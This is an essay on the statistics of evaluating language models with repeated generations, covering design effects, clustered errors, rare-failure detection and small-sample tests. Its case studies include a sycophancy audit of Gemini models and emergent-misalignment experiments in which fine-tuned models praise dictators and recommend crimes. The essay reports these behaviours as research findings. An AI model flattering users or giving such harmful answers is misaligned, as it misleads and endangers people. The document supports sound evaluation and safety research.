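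Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, make the same argument for tests of AI agents. With a fixed total of runs, the second variance term is constant, so the best design uses as many tasks as possible. They calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. This assumes that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.83, higher than any they measured. At the lowest value they measured, 0.304, the standard error would still be 61% lower.

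### Estimating the correlation and the standard error

In this invented example, a model answers four prompts five times each:

| Prompt | Refusals | Rate | Variance within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0 |

The average variance within a prompt is 0.1. The variance of the four rates is 0.227, but part of this is sampling noise, because each rate is estimated from only five generations. Subtracting that part, 0.1/5, leaves 0.207 for the variance between prompts. So $\rho$ is 0.207/0.307, or about 0.67, and the 20 generations carry about as much information as 5.4 independent observations.

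The subtraction matters when there are few repeats. With two generations per prompt, omitting it would give an apparent $\rho$ of about 0.33 even if all prompts had the same true rate. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues print omits it, but this makes little difference with the 64 runs per question used in most of their tests.

Miller recommends calculating the standard error of the average by first averaging the scores for each question, then using only the variation between these averages. In the example, this gives a standard error of 24 points. Pooling all 20 scores as if they were independent gives only 11.

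Clustered standard errors, which Miller takes from the social sciences, are an alternative that also works when some prompts have more generations than others. With $N$ scores in total, the formula is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{pooled}}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \sum_j \sum_{l \neq j}(y_{ij} - \bar y)(y_{il} - \bar y)}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of generations from the same prompt. A pair adds to the standard error if both scores lie on the same side of the overall average, and reduces it if they lie on opposite sides. If repeats always agree, each prompt counts as about one observation. If they are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

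In the example, the clustered standard error is 21 points, which is lower than 24 because the formula does not correct for having only four prompts. A confidence interval from few prompts also needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, such as 2.36 for eight prompts.

Some researchers run a test several times and estimate the noise from the spread of the total scores. Keeping the score of every generation allows a far more accurate estimate, which averages the variance within each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the two methods. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

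### How large the correlation is in practice

In Miller's example, the prompts' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between prompts is 1/12, the variance within them is 1/6, and $\rho$ is a third. Compared with one generation per prompt, two generations reduce the variance of the average by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds.

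Measured values are often higher. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations of 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, which tests agents that use tools, and of 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires agents to combine several documents. They used 50 FRAMES questions. At 64 runs each, the 3,200 runs would be worth only 70 to 99 independent observations. Yet one of the formulas they recommend for the standard error divides by the total number of runs, which would make the confidence intervals about six to seven times too narrow here.

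The correlation depends on the model as well as the prompts. On the hardest GAIA questions, it was 0.304 for GPT-4o, which got 6.6% right, and 0.629 for GPT-5, which got 44.2% right. Repeated scores from a judge, a language model that grades answers, are also correlated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times and found correlations of 0.575 and 0.774. A researcher therefore needs to run a pilot with her own model, prompts and measure.

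### An audit of flattery in Gemini models

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports the design effect of a large behavioural experiment. It tested eight variants of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Each variant answered 350 prompts under three conditions: no system prompt, a short instruction to challenge false premises, and a longer reasoning procedure. Nearly all of the 8,400 combinations of variant, prompt and condition ran at least once, and 433 re-runs brought the total to 8,830 responses. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5.

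The main statistical tests treated these responses as independent. But the intraclass correlation by prompt was 0.171, and each prompt had about 25 responses. This gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716, so Keough warns that the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. Collecting more responses to the same 350 prompts could raise the effective sample size to at most about 2,050.

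This correlation is a poor guide to repeated generations because only about 5% of the rows are re-runs of the same prompt on the same model under the same condition. The other responses to a prompt come from different models or conditions, whose differences add to the variance within prompts. Repeats from one model under one condition would probably agree more closely, so each repeat would add less information.

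The main effects remained significant in a clustered analysis. Keough had found that Gemini 2.5 was more sycophantic than versions 2.0 and 3.0. He checked this with the Friedman test, which ranks the three versions within each prompt, so it has 350 units instead of 8,830. The test statistic was 243, compared with 294 in the original analysis, and anything above 6 is significant at the 5% level.

Giving all versions the same prompts helped the comparison between them. If a prompt draws flattery from every model, it raises all three scores and has little effect on their ranking. The factor of 2.3 therefore applies to an average over all responses, but not necessarily to a difference between versions.

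The re-runs also give 87 combinations five times the normal weight, because each appears five times. Without a system prompt, sycophancy rose by 0.74 points from version 2.0 to 2.5, or by 0.78 points with only one response kept per combination. The effect of the extra weight was small here, but averaging within each combination first would have avoided it.

### Activations before and during the answer

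A language model uses randomness only to sample tokens, not to compute activations. At the last token of the prompt, it has not yet sampled anything, so 50 generations from one prompt all have the same activation there, apart from tiny rounding differences. For this activation, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of prompts.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) used the activation at this token, which the sampled answer cannot influence. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice while a system prompt told the models to be malicious. This training makes a model less likely to misbehave once that prompt is removed, but other system prompts can bring the behaviour back. To predict which ones would, they compared the activation under each system prompt with activations from training. They measured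 the behaviour on different questions, so that shared question content could not produce a correlation, and sampled 50 responses to each question.

Repeated generations are useful for the behavioural half of such a study. If a model misbehaves in half of its responses to a question, 50 responses give the rate to within about 14 percentage points, whereas one response shows only whether it misbehaved that time. But each question supplies only one activation, however many responses are generated. If a researcher trained a probe on 50 rows per question, a random split would put copies of the same activation in both the training and test sets. She should use one row per question, with the observed rate as the label.

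Each activation during the answer depends only on the tokens up to and including its own position, so two generations from the same prompt have identical activations until their wording first differs. If 40 of 50 answers begin with "I can't help", those 40 provide only one distinct activation at each of these opening tokens. Activations at later positions, and averages over whole answers, differ between generations. A researcher can estimate how much the repeats add by reducing each activation to one number, such as a probe's score, and estimating $\rho$ from these numbers.

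When the answer is a single token, such as A or B, sampling is unnecessary because the model's probability for that token is the prompt's exact rate. Miller recommends using this probability where possible because it removes all the variance within prompts. In the example with evenly spread rates, one run per prompt then gives as much precision as infinitely many samples per prompt. This does not work if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the answer then depends on the sampled reasoning.

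### Temperature zero

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so every repeat should give the same text. Researchers sometimes set it to zero to remove noise, but Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature.

His example again has rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, one generation per prompt has a variance of 1/12 between prompts plus 1/6 within them, or 1/4 in total. At temperature zero, if the answer is a single token with two options, every rate above 50% becomes 100% and every other rate becomes 0%. The total variance is still 1/4, but it is now all between prompts, so repeated generations cannot reduce it. The average can also change. If the true rates are spread evenly between 33% and 100%, their average is 67%, but at temperature zero it is 75%.

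Wang found a similar pattern in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from sampling answers, while at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Repeated generations at temperature zero are not always identical. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which nondeterminism in the computing infrastructure shifted results by up to nine percentage points at this setting. This variation comes from the hardware and software that run the model, so it cannot replace sampling from the model's distribution of answers.

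### When repeats are worth having

If a claim is only about the prompts tested, the variance between prompts is irrelevant. Wang compares this case to a driving theory test with a published list of questions. If a developer generates 50 responses to each of eight requests and $\rho$ is 0.3, the interval for the model's refusal rate is about plus or minus 4 points for those eight requests and plus or minus 19 points for requests of that kind in general.

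Repeats also make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as one generation, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of generations per prompt:

$$k = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

At $\rho = 0.3$, the optimal number of generations per prompt is about 5 if adding a prompt takes as many resources as ten generations, and about 15 if it takes as many as a hundred. Once a researcher has used every available prompt, they can only increase precision by adding more generations.

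The third case is rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ generations show no misbehaviour is $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 2%, this chance is 90% for 5 generations and 5% for 150. The 95% upper confidence limit on $p$ is 45% after 5 generations without misbehaviour and 2% after 150.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared 5 draws per prompt with 150 on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test. They used two small open models at a temperature of 0.2 and collected the two sets of draws in separate runs.

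| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 draws per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 draws per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe response in 5 draws | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe response in 150 draws | 1,554 | 290 |

Five draws per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate, which hardly changed with thirty times as many. But five draws missed many of the prompts that can produce an unsafe response. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen gave only safe responses in five draws, 790 (16%) produced an unsafe one in the larger run.

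The failures were also concentrated in certain prompts. If all prompts had the same 7.5% failure rate, about 1,840 of them would have produced at least one failure in 5 draws, but only 771 did.

The larger counts depend on the judge, which agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 responses. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand at random, 14% of completely safe prompts would have at least one false failure in 150 draws. Only 290 of Gemma's prompts, or 5%, had a flagged failure, so random errors on its responses must have been rarer than one in a thousand. But a judge may also make repeated errors on particular prompts. Some of the newly found failures could therefore be mistakes.

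A researcher can also concentrate the extra draws on the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the 5-draw results and the text of the prompts, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25% of Qwen's later failures and 19% of Gemma's. This finds failures efficiently, but the failure rate among the chosen prompts overstates the rate for the whole set.

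### The same prompts under two conditions

Many experiments on internals ask whether an intervention changes behaviour, not how common the behaviour is. If both conditions use the same prompts, each prompt's $b_i$ cancels in the difference. What remains between prompts is the variation in the effect itself. If its variance is $\sigma_d^2$ and the sampling noise is equal in both conditions, the difference has a variance of

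$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

If the intervention has a similar effect on every prompt, $\sigma_d^2$ is small and most of the variance comes from sampling answers. Repeats then help much more than they do when estimating a single average.

Wang found that this was typical of comparisons between language models on the same questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the difference between two models typically has to be about 11 points to be significant if the analysis uses one answer per problem and doesn't pair the two models' results by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

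In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error from sampling answers was about six times the standard error from the choice of questions. This corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.03 for the difference between the runs. At that value, 8 prompts with 50 generations each would be worth about 172 independent observations instead of 25.

This is consistent with the advice from Mustahsan and colleagues to use more tasks. With a fixed number of generations, spreading them over more prompts never increases the variance. But Wang's benchmarks have a fixed number of questions, so repeats are the only way to collect more data.

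Interventions on activations may also behave differently from Wang's pairs of models. In tests by Braun and colleagues, steering often had the opposite of the intended effect, so $\sigma_d^2$ can be large. Eight prompts are too few to estimate it well.

### Wordings, judges and similar prompts

Dividing the variance into two parts leaves out choices that apply to the whole experiment. If every prompt uses the same instructions, their wording may raise or lower all the scores together, and neither more prompts nor more generations will average this out. Messing therefore adds the wording, the temperature and the judge to the model. With one judge and without the temperature terms, the variance for $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ repeats is

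$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item} \times \text{wording}}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NVR}$$

The third term allows for wordings that affect some items more than others. Repeats reduce only the last term.

Messing estimated such components in a safety test where three judges classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe. He varied the wording of the judges' instructions and the temperature, and repeated every combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 calls. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and wording for 4%. He projected that using three wordings and three judges, with no repeats, would give a standard error 49% lower than using one wording and one judge. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, would lower it by another 3% at about 13 times the cost.

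The exact shares may not apply elsewhere. About 94% of the responses were safe, and the judges' share rose from 44% to 87% under a logistic model. The 4% share for wording is likely an underestimate, because a language model wrote the alternative wordings and they were probably more alike than wordings by different researchers would be.

In Keough's audit, four judges each scored 1,200 of the responses three times. Differences between responses accounted for 67% of the variance in the votes. Of the remaining variance, about half came from differences between judges and 46% from differences between repeated votes by the same judge. Taking three votes from one judge, as Keough did in the main study, therefore reduces only about half of the noise.

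Different prompts may not be independent either. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use a hierarchical model, which estimates a rate for each group of prompts using data from the other groups as well. The method converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, then uses these vectors to estimate the number of groups and which prompts belong to each, so the researcher does not have to define the groups in advance. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, it reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

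The approach assumes that prompts with similar meanings have similar outcomes. Broadwater and Broadwater's data offer some support for this. They ranked the prompts that had not yet failed, using only their similarity to prompts that had. The top 10% contained 2.4 times as many of Qwen's later failures as a random 10% would, and 1.7 times as many of Gemma's. But the relationship is loose, and two prompts on the same subject can still get very different responses.

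## Emergent misalignment: generations, prompts, training runs and one model

Research on emergent misalignment relies heavily on repeated generations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the same kind of misalignment with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

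The effect's frequency depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Later studies often reuse the eight, known as the canonical questions.

### Two experiments on one model

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, looks for the cause inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf had the model read the same text twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after one that described the writer as cautious. He used the differences in activations to extract up to four directions at each of three layers, and he calls the space they span a persona subspace.

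In the first experiment, he fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice and removed the subspace throughout training. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions at one layer, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

He switched the removal off before testing, so the test shows what the model had learned without the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 27.7% misaligned answers, and fine-tuning without the subspace gave none. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. (The intervention also stopped the model from giving the bad financial advice it was trained on, so it may remove more than misalignment.)

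The second experiment compared fine-tuning on insecure code with fine-tuning on the same code framed as teaching material. In both experiments, a larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

### How many prompts a sign-flip test needs

For the second experiment, each fine-tuned model answered the eight canonical questions 50 times. That makes 400 answers per model, but only eight prompts. Nadaf treats the prompt as the independent unit and compares models with a sign-flip test:

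1. For each prompt, compute the difference between the two models' results.
2. Average these differences over the prompts.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random and compute the average again. Repeat this many times. If the models do not really differ, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign.
4. The p-value is the share of sign patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

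With $n$ prompts there are $2^n$ sign patterns. The real pattern and its mirror image always count as extreme, so a two-sided p-value cannot be smaller than $2/2^n$:

| Prompts | Sign patterns | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0020 |

Six prompts are therefore the minimum for significance at the 5% level, and with exactly six, all the differences must have the same sign. Extra generations make each difference more precise but do not change the table. Prompts on which the models do not differ don't count toward the six, because flipping the sign of zero changes nothing.

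Testing several interventions raises the number of prompts needed for a significant result. Nadaf compared 17 conditions with the same baseline and applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With eight prompts, the corrected two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.13, and at least ten prompts would be needed. Nadaf used 83 prompts for these comparisons, well above that minimum.

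### Two averages of the same 2,100 answers

The first experiment used 83 prompts. In each training run, the model gave 50 answers to each of the eight canonical questions and four answers to each of 75 prompts from a wider set. Three runs with different random seeds produced 2,100 answers, of which 23.0% were misaligned. The headline figure of 27.7% is the average of the 83 prompts' misalignment rates.

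The two figures differ because the canonical questions supply 57% of the answers but make up only 10% of the prompts. Given the number of answers per prompt, only one split fits both averages:

| | Answers | Misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 canonical questions | 1,200 | 226 | 18.8% |
| 75 prompts from the wider set | 900 | 258 | 28.7% |
| All answers weighted equally | 2,100 | 484 | 23.0% |
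| All prompts weighted equally | 2,100 | 484 | 27.7% |

Nadaf reports an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%, from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the 83 prompts. Treating the 2,100 answers as independent would instead give 21.2% to 24.8% around the raw share, an interval that excludes 27.7%. Under the same assumption, an interval centred on 27.7% would be 25.8% to 29.6%.

The reported interval is about 3.5 times as wide as it would be if the answers were independent, so the variance is about 12 times as large. The 2,100 answers therefore carry about as much information as 175 independent ones. Unequal numbers of answers per prompt would by themselves roughly double the variance. The rest of the increase comes from the similarity between answers to the same prompt, with an implied intraclass correlation of about 0.43. Even with unlimited answers to the same 83 prompts, the interval would only shrink from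 about plus or minus 6.6 points to 6.3.

Some prompts elicit misalignment much more readily than others. On 25 of the 83 prompts, no answer was misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as uneven across questions. They found that activations recorded on the evaluation prompts before the narrow fine-tuning could predict the alignment scores after it, so at least part of the unevenness seems to be a stable property of the prompts.

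The interval describes how much the average might change with other prompts of the same kind. Nadaf dropped three categories of questions because a pilot had produced no misaligned answers to them, so the 27.7% is not an estimate for ordinary questions.

### When no misaligned answer appears

After the subspace was removed in training, none of the 2,100 answers was misaligned. The paper gives a bootstrap interval from 0% to 0%, but a bootstrap can only redraw what is in the data, and redrawing zeros always gives zero. A better measure is the 95% upper limit, which the previous section used for rare behaviour. After $N$ units without a single event, it is

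$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

For large $N$, this is close to $3/N$. The result depends on what $N$ counts:

| Unit | Number without a misaligned answer | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| Prompt | 83 | 3.5% |
| Training run | 3 | 63% |

The 0.14% limit applies to new answers from the same three fine-tuned models to the same prompts in the same proportions. If every prompt counts equally, as in the 27.7% figure, the limit for these prompts is about 0.3%, because most of them had only 12 answers across the three runs.

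The 3.5% limit applies to the share of new prompts from the same population that would produce at least one misaligned answer if each were asked as many times as in Nadaf's experiment. A larger share could produce one if asked more often, since a prompt with a 5% misalignment rate has a 54% chance of giving 12 harmless answers in a row. The 3.5% limit also applies to the average misalignment rate over new prompts, but the average would be that high only if 3.5% of prompts always produced misaligned answers and the rest never did.

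Both limits are far below 27.7%, so the removal clearly had a large effect on these models. The evidence would have been much weaker with only the eight canonical questions and one training run. Zero misaligned answers out of 400 would then give an upper limit of 0.7% when counting answers, but 31% when counting prompts.

The random-subspace control is less convincing than the reported zero. Nadaf used the same random subspace in all three training runs, which has the same weakness as a single random steering vector. He also notes that a random subspace contains much less of the activations than the persona subspace does. Removing another heavily used set of directions might therefore also have reduced misalignment.

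### A contrast in gradients but not in answers

To compare insecure and educational code, Nadaf also took a measurement before any training. He paired each prompt with a misaligned and an aligned answer, and used the gradient to calculate how the first training step would change the model's preference between them. This required no sampled answers.

The first step on insecure code raised the preference for the misaligned answer more than the first step on educational code did on 52 of 75 prompts. The p-value was 0.0001, the smallest that 10,000 random sign patterns could give. The difference was only about 7% of either dataset's effect, but it was detectable because the two datasets had almost the same effect on any given prompt, with a correlation of 0.99 across prompts. By the usual approximation, detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 31 prompts if the analysis pairs the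 results by prompt, and about 2,400 prompts per dataset if it doesn't.

The models' answers after training did not show the same contrast. These are the rates of misaligned answers to the canonical questions at the end of training:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5.25% | 4.25% | 2.25% |
| Educational code | 6.00% | 8.00% | 7.75% |

This is the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. But the experiment had too little power to show an effect of the framing across prompts, so the result is not evidence that the framing has no effect on answers. Three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned answer from any of these models. Only five could show a difference, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value was 0.0625.

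The scoring reduced the statistical power further. For the model trained on financial advice, more than four fifths of the alignment scores were either 20 or 30, and the threshold for misalignment lies between them. The misalignment rate therefore largely reflects how often the judge chose 20 instead of 30, so Nadaf uses log-probabilities to support claims about small effects and judged answers only for claims about large ones.

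The two results measure different things, so more prompts might not bring them into agreement. A first training step on harmless chat data raised the preference for misaligned answers even more than a first step on insecure code, so a large increase is not evidence that training will produce a misaligned model. The gradient result is evidence that the framing changes the first step of training, but it is still unclear whether the framing changes this model's answers.

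### What counts as one prompt

Nadaf defines a cluster as a prompt together with its paraphrases and all the answers to it. But his breakdown of the 75 clusters by category lists 32 of them under the eight canonical questions. Six of those questions have five clusters each, apparently the original and four paraphrases. Grouping the gradient results accordingly gives:

| | Clusters | Insecure code higher | Mean difference (millions) |
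|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical questions and paraphrases | 32 | 28 (88%) | 2.27 |
| Other questions | 43 | 24 (56%) | 0.57 |
| All | 75 | 52 (69%) | 1.30 |

(The unit is the change in log-probability per unit of training step. Only the relative sizes matter here.)

The canonical questions and their paraphrases account for three quarters of the total effect. On the other 43 prompts, the 24 to 19 split could easily be due to chance. If results on these prompts vary as much as those on the full set, the interval for their mean difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.3.

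Counting all wordings of a question as one unit leaves 51 questions. The mean difference then falls to 0.79, with an interval of very roughly 0.1 to 1.5. The contrast probably holds, but the evidence is much weaker than a p-value of 0.0001 suggests. Splitting the data after seeing the results can mislead, so the difference between the two groups is mainly a reason to repeat the measurement on new questions.

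The same regrouping raises the upper limit for the zero result from 3.5% to 5.7%. The eight canonical questions appear both on their own and within the wider set, so the 83 clusters also come from 51 questions.

Nor can the cluster counts of different experiments be added together, because Nadaf formed them by different rules:

| Experiment | What defines a cluster | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| First training step | prompt identifier, ignoring repeated rows | 75 |
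| Removal of the subspace | identifier assigned to each test prompt | 83 |
| Mixing several kinds of bad data | prompt text, after removing prompts close to the training topics | 52 |

The three counts add up to 210, but the 83 clusters include all of the 75, which include all of the 52. Agreement between these experiments therefore doesn't show that the results replicate on new questions. Nadaf makes this point himself and gives no total.

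### Three training runs

None of the three training runs without the subspace produced a misaligned answer. This result alone shows only that, with 95% confidence, at least 37% of such runs would produce no misaligned answers. The reported interval of 21.3% to 34.6% for ordinary fine-tuning excludes variation between runs, because the bootstrap pools the three runs and resamples only prompts.

The comparison of insecure and educational code can establish little with three runs per group. Every educational run had a higher rate than every insecure one, so the groups separated completely. But six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of those are this extreme, so the permutation p-value is 0.10. With four runs per group, it could have been as low as 0.029. A t-test on the same six rates gives about 0.04, but it assumes that rates are normally distributed across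 runs, and three runs per group are too few to check that. These results also apply only to the eight questions that the models answered.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. The rates after training on insecure code have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Under the same assumption of normality, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.8 to 9.6 points.

Nadaf included the variation between training runs in his experiment on mixing several kinds of bad data. Some training conditions had several runs and others had only one, so he estimated the variance between runs from the repeated conditions and added it to the intervals for the single-run conditions. This assumes that all the conditions vary equally from run to run. The standard deviation between runs was only about 0.2 on a scale where the main effect was 12.6, so three runs can be enough when the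 effect is large and the measure is stable.

### One model

The study tests only one model. Nadaf states that none of its findings are established for other models, model families, sizes or fine-tuning methods. The method used in the study trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* tested a similar removal on other models in the same family. Removal again reduced misalignment without eliminating it, from 4.75% to 1.6% in one model and from 21.4% to 9.8% in another, in which the researchers had fine-tuned all the weights. Steering a third model away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, but each condition had only one run.

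The rate of emergent misalignment varies widely between models. According to the same paper, fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. In Nadaf's runs, the rate was between 2% and 5%. Nadaf also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment largely did not appear in other open models.

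## Sign errors in mathematics: what pooled cohorts show and hide

Nadaf's experiments examine one model closely. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, discussed earlier for its surplus of wrong minus signs, runs the same experiment on five models with 3,253 cases. Its individual claims rest on far fewer cases, because the researchers split them by model, task and type of answer. They also publish the counts for each part, so readers can calculate what a single total would have hidden.

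### Ten cells and four cohorts

The study concerns solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B computed the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which means adding and subtracting products of its entries. It wrote a minus sign instead of a plus before the third term and got 323 instead of 83.

The five models, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, each calculated determinants and integrals that require integration by parts, a calculus rule whose formula contains a minus sign. The researchers kept the wrong solutions whose only error was a sign, along with correct solutions that had a sign at a similar step. They measured activations only at the token just before the sign in each solution, so each case comes from a separate solution.

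The five models and two tasks give ten cells, each with up to four cohorts: errors with a minus sign, errors with a plus sign, correct minus signs and correct plus signs. The researchers used 1,000 discovery cases to choose which layers to study and to set pass marks for their predictions, then tested the predictions on 2,253 held-out cases from new problems.

The number of errors per cell ranges from 36 (Qwen's integrals) to 237 (Mistral's determinants). These sizes depend partly on how many problems the researchers ran. Gemma solved 88% of its determinants correctly, so they needed 4,050 problems to collect 218 usable errors, while Qwen supplied 206 from 675 problems. The paper lists 132 of Qwen's errors on integrals as ready for experiments, but the analysis covers only the 36 for which the researchers ran the layer-by-layer measurements.

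Pooled across cohorts, 68% of the errors have a minus sign, but the share is 40% for Gemma's determinants and 100% for Qwen's integrals. Qwen wrote no plus sign in any of the 111 integral cases, right or wrong. The researchers take this to mean that Qwen never writes a plus sign at that step, but if the cases are independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of plus signs is 2.7%. These cases also cannot show how an intervention would affect plus signs, and the researchers say they do not count them as evidence that their intervention leaves plus signs alone.

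### Steering in each cell

To change the sign that a model writes, the researchers subtracted a direction from its activations. They did not estimate this direction from examples. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final activation by a stored vector for that token. The researchers took the vector for "−", subtracted the one for "+", adjusted the result for the model's final normalisation step and scaled it to length 1. With $\hat d$ for this direction, they changed the output $h$ of two late layers to

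$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of $h$ along $\hat d$. With $\alpha = 3$, the strength used for the main results, it reverses that part and doubles its size. A case counts as flipped if the written sign had the higher logit before the change and the opposite sign has the higher logit after it. A random direction of matching size flipped only 1 of 923 errors with a minus sign.

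These are the results for held-out errors with a minus sign. The intervals are calculated from the counts using Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula in small samples.

| Cell | Flipped | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | 17 of 41 | 41% | 28–57% |
| Mistral, determinants | 39 of 114 | 34% | 26–43% |
| Phi, determinants | 5 of 122 | 4% | 2–9% |
| Llama, determinants | 42 of 121 | 35% | 27–44% |
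| Qwen, determinants | 6 of 25 | 24% | 11–43% |
| Gemma, integrals | 15 of 28 | 54% | 36–70% |
| Mistral, integrals | 39 of 56 | 70% | 57–80% |
| Phi, integrals | 3 of 68 | 4% | 2–12% |
| Llama, integrals | 13 of 14 | 93% | 69–99% |
| Qwen, integrals | 10 of 25 | 40% | 23–59% |
| **All ten** | **189 of 614** | **31%** | **27–35%** |

The paper's main conclusion comes from comparing these cells. In all five models, the sign usually becomes visible in the late layers, but the effect of changing those layers varies widely between models. Phi's errors are among the most consistently late, yet steering hardly affects them. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that locating a decision inside a model also gives control over it, and Phi provides one, with 190 cases across two tasks.

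The researchers also try to explain which models can be steered, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They call a layer a stamp if it favours the minus sign whichever sign the model writes, and an amplifier if it favours whichever sign the model is writing. They conclude that stamps respond to steering and amplifiers resist it. But Llama, their clearest amplifier, has the highest flip rate on integrals, while Qwen, their clearest stamp, has flip rates of only 24% and 40%. Gemma's main layer acts as a stamp on determinant errors and an amplifier on integral errors, yet its flip rate is higher on integrals. Because the theory is about differences between models, its sample is only five models, and at least two of them fit it poorly.

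### The pooled rate as a weighted average

The pooled rate of 31% is a poor description of every model. If cell $i$ has $x_i$ flips in $n_i$ cases and a rate of $\hat p_i = x_i/n_i$, the pooled rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i x_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \sum_i w_i \hat p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the cell's share of all cases. Phi's two cells have 31% of the weight and a combined flip rate of 4%. The other eight cells have 69% of the weight and a combined flip rate of 43%. The overall flip rate, 31%, lies between these two rates. Qwen's rate is the closest to it, at 32% (16 of 50), but that is an average of 24% and 40%, and Qwen supplies only 8% of the cases.

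The interval of 27% to 35% shows how much the total might change with new cases in the same proportions, but doesn't include this variation between cells. There is no reason to be interested in those proportions, which depend on how many problems the researchers generated, how often each model failed and which cases were excluded. For example, the researchers excluded errors in which the written sign's advantage was largest in the first few layers. This removed 48 of Qwen's 73 held-out determinant errors with a minus sign, leaving 25.

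Of these 614 errors, 31% flipped, but the average flip rate rises to 40% when each of the ten combinations of model and task gets the same weight. A reader who wants to know what steering would do to a particular model needs the rate for that model and task.

Pooling the models is just as misleading for the other three cohorts. This table gives the percentage of determinant cases in which steering changed the sign, using both batches where available:

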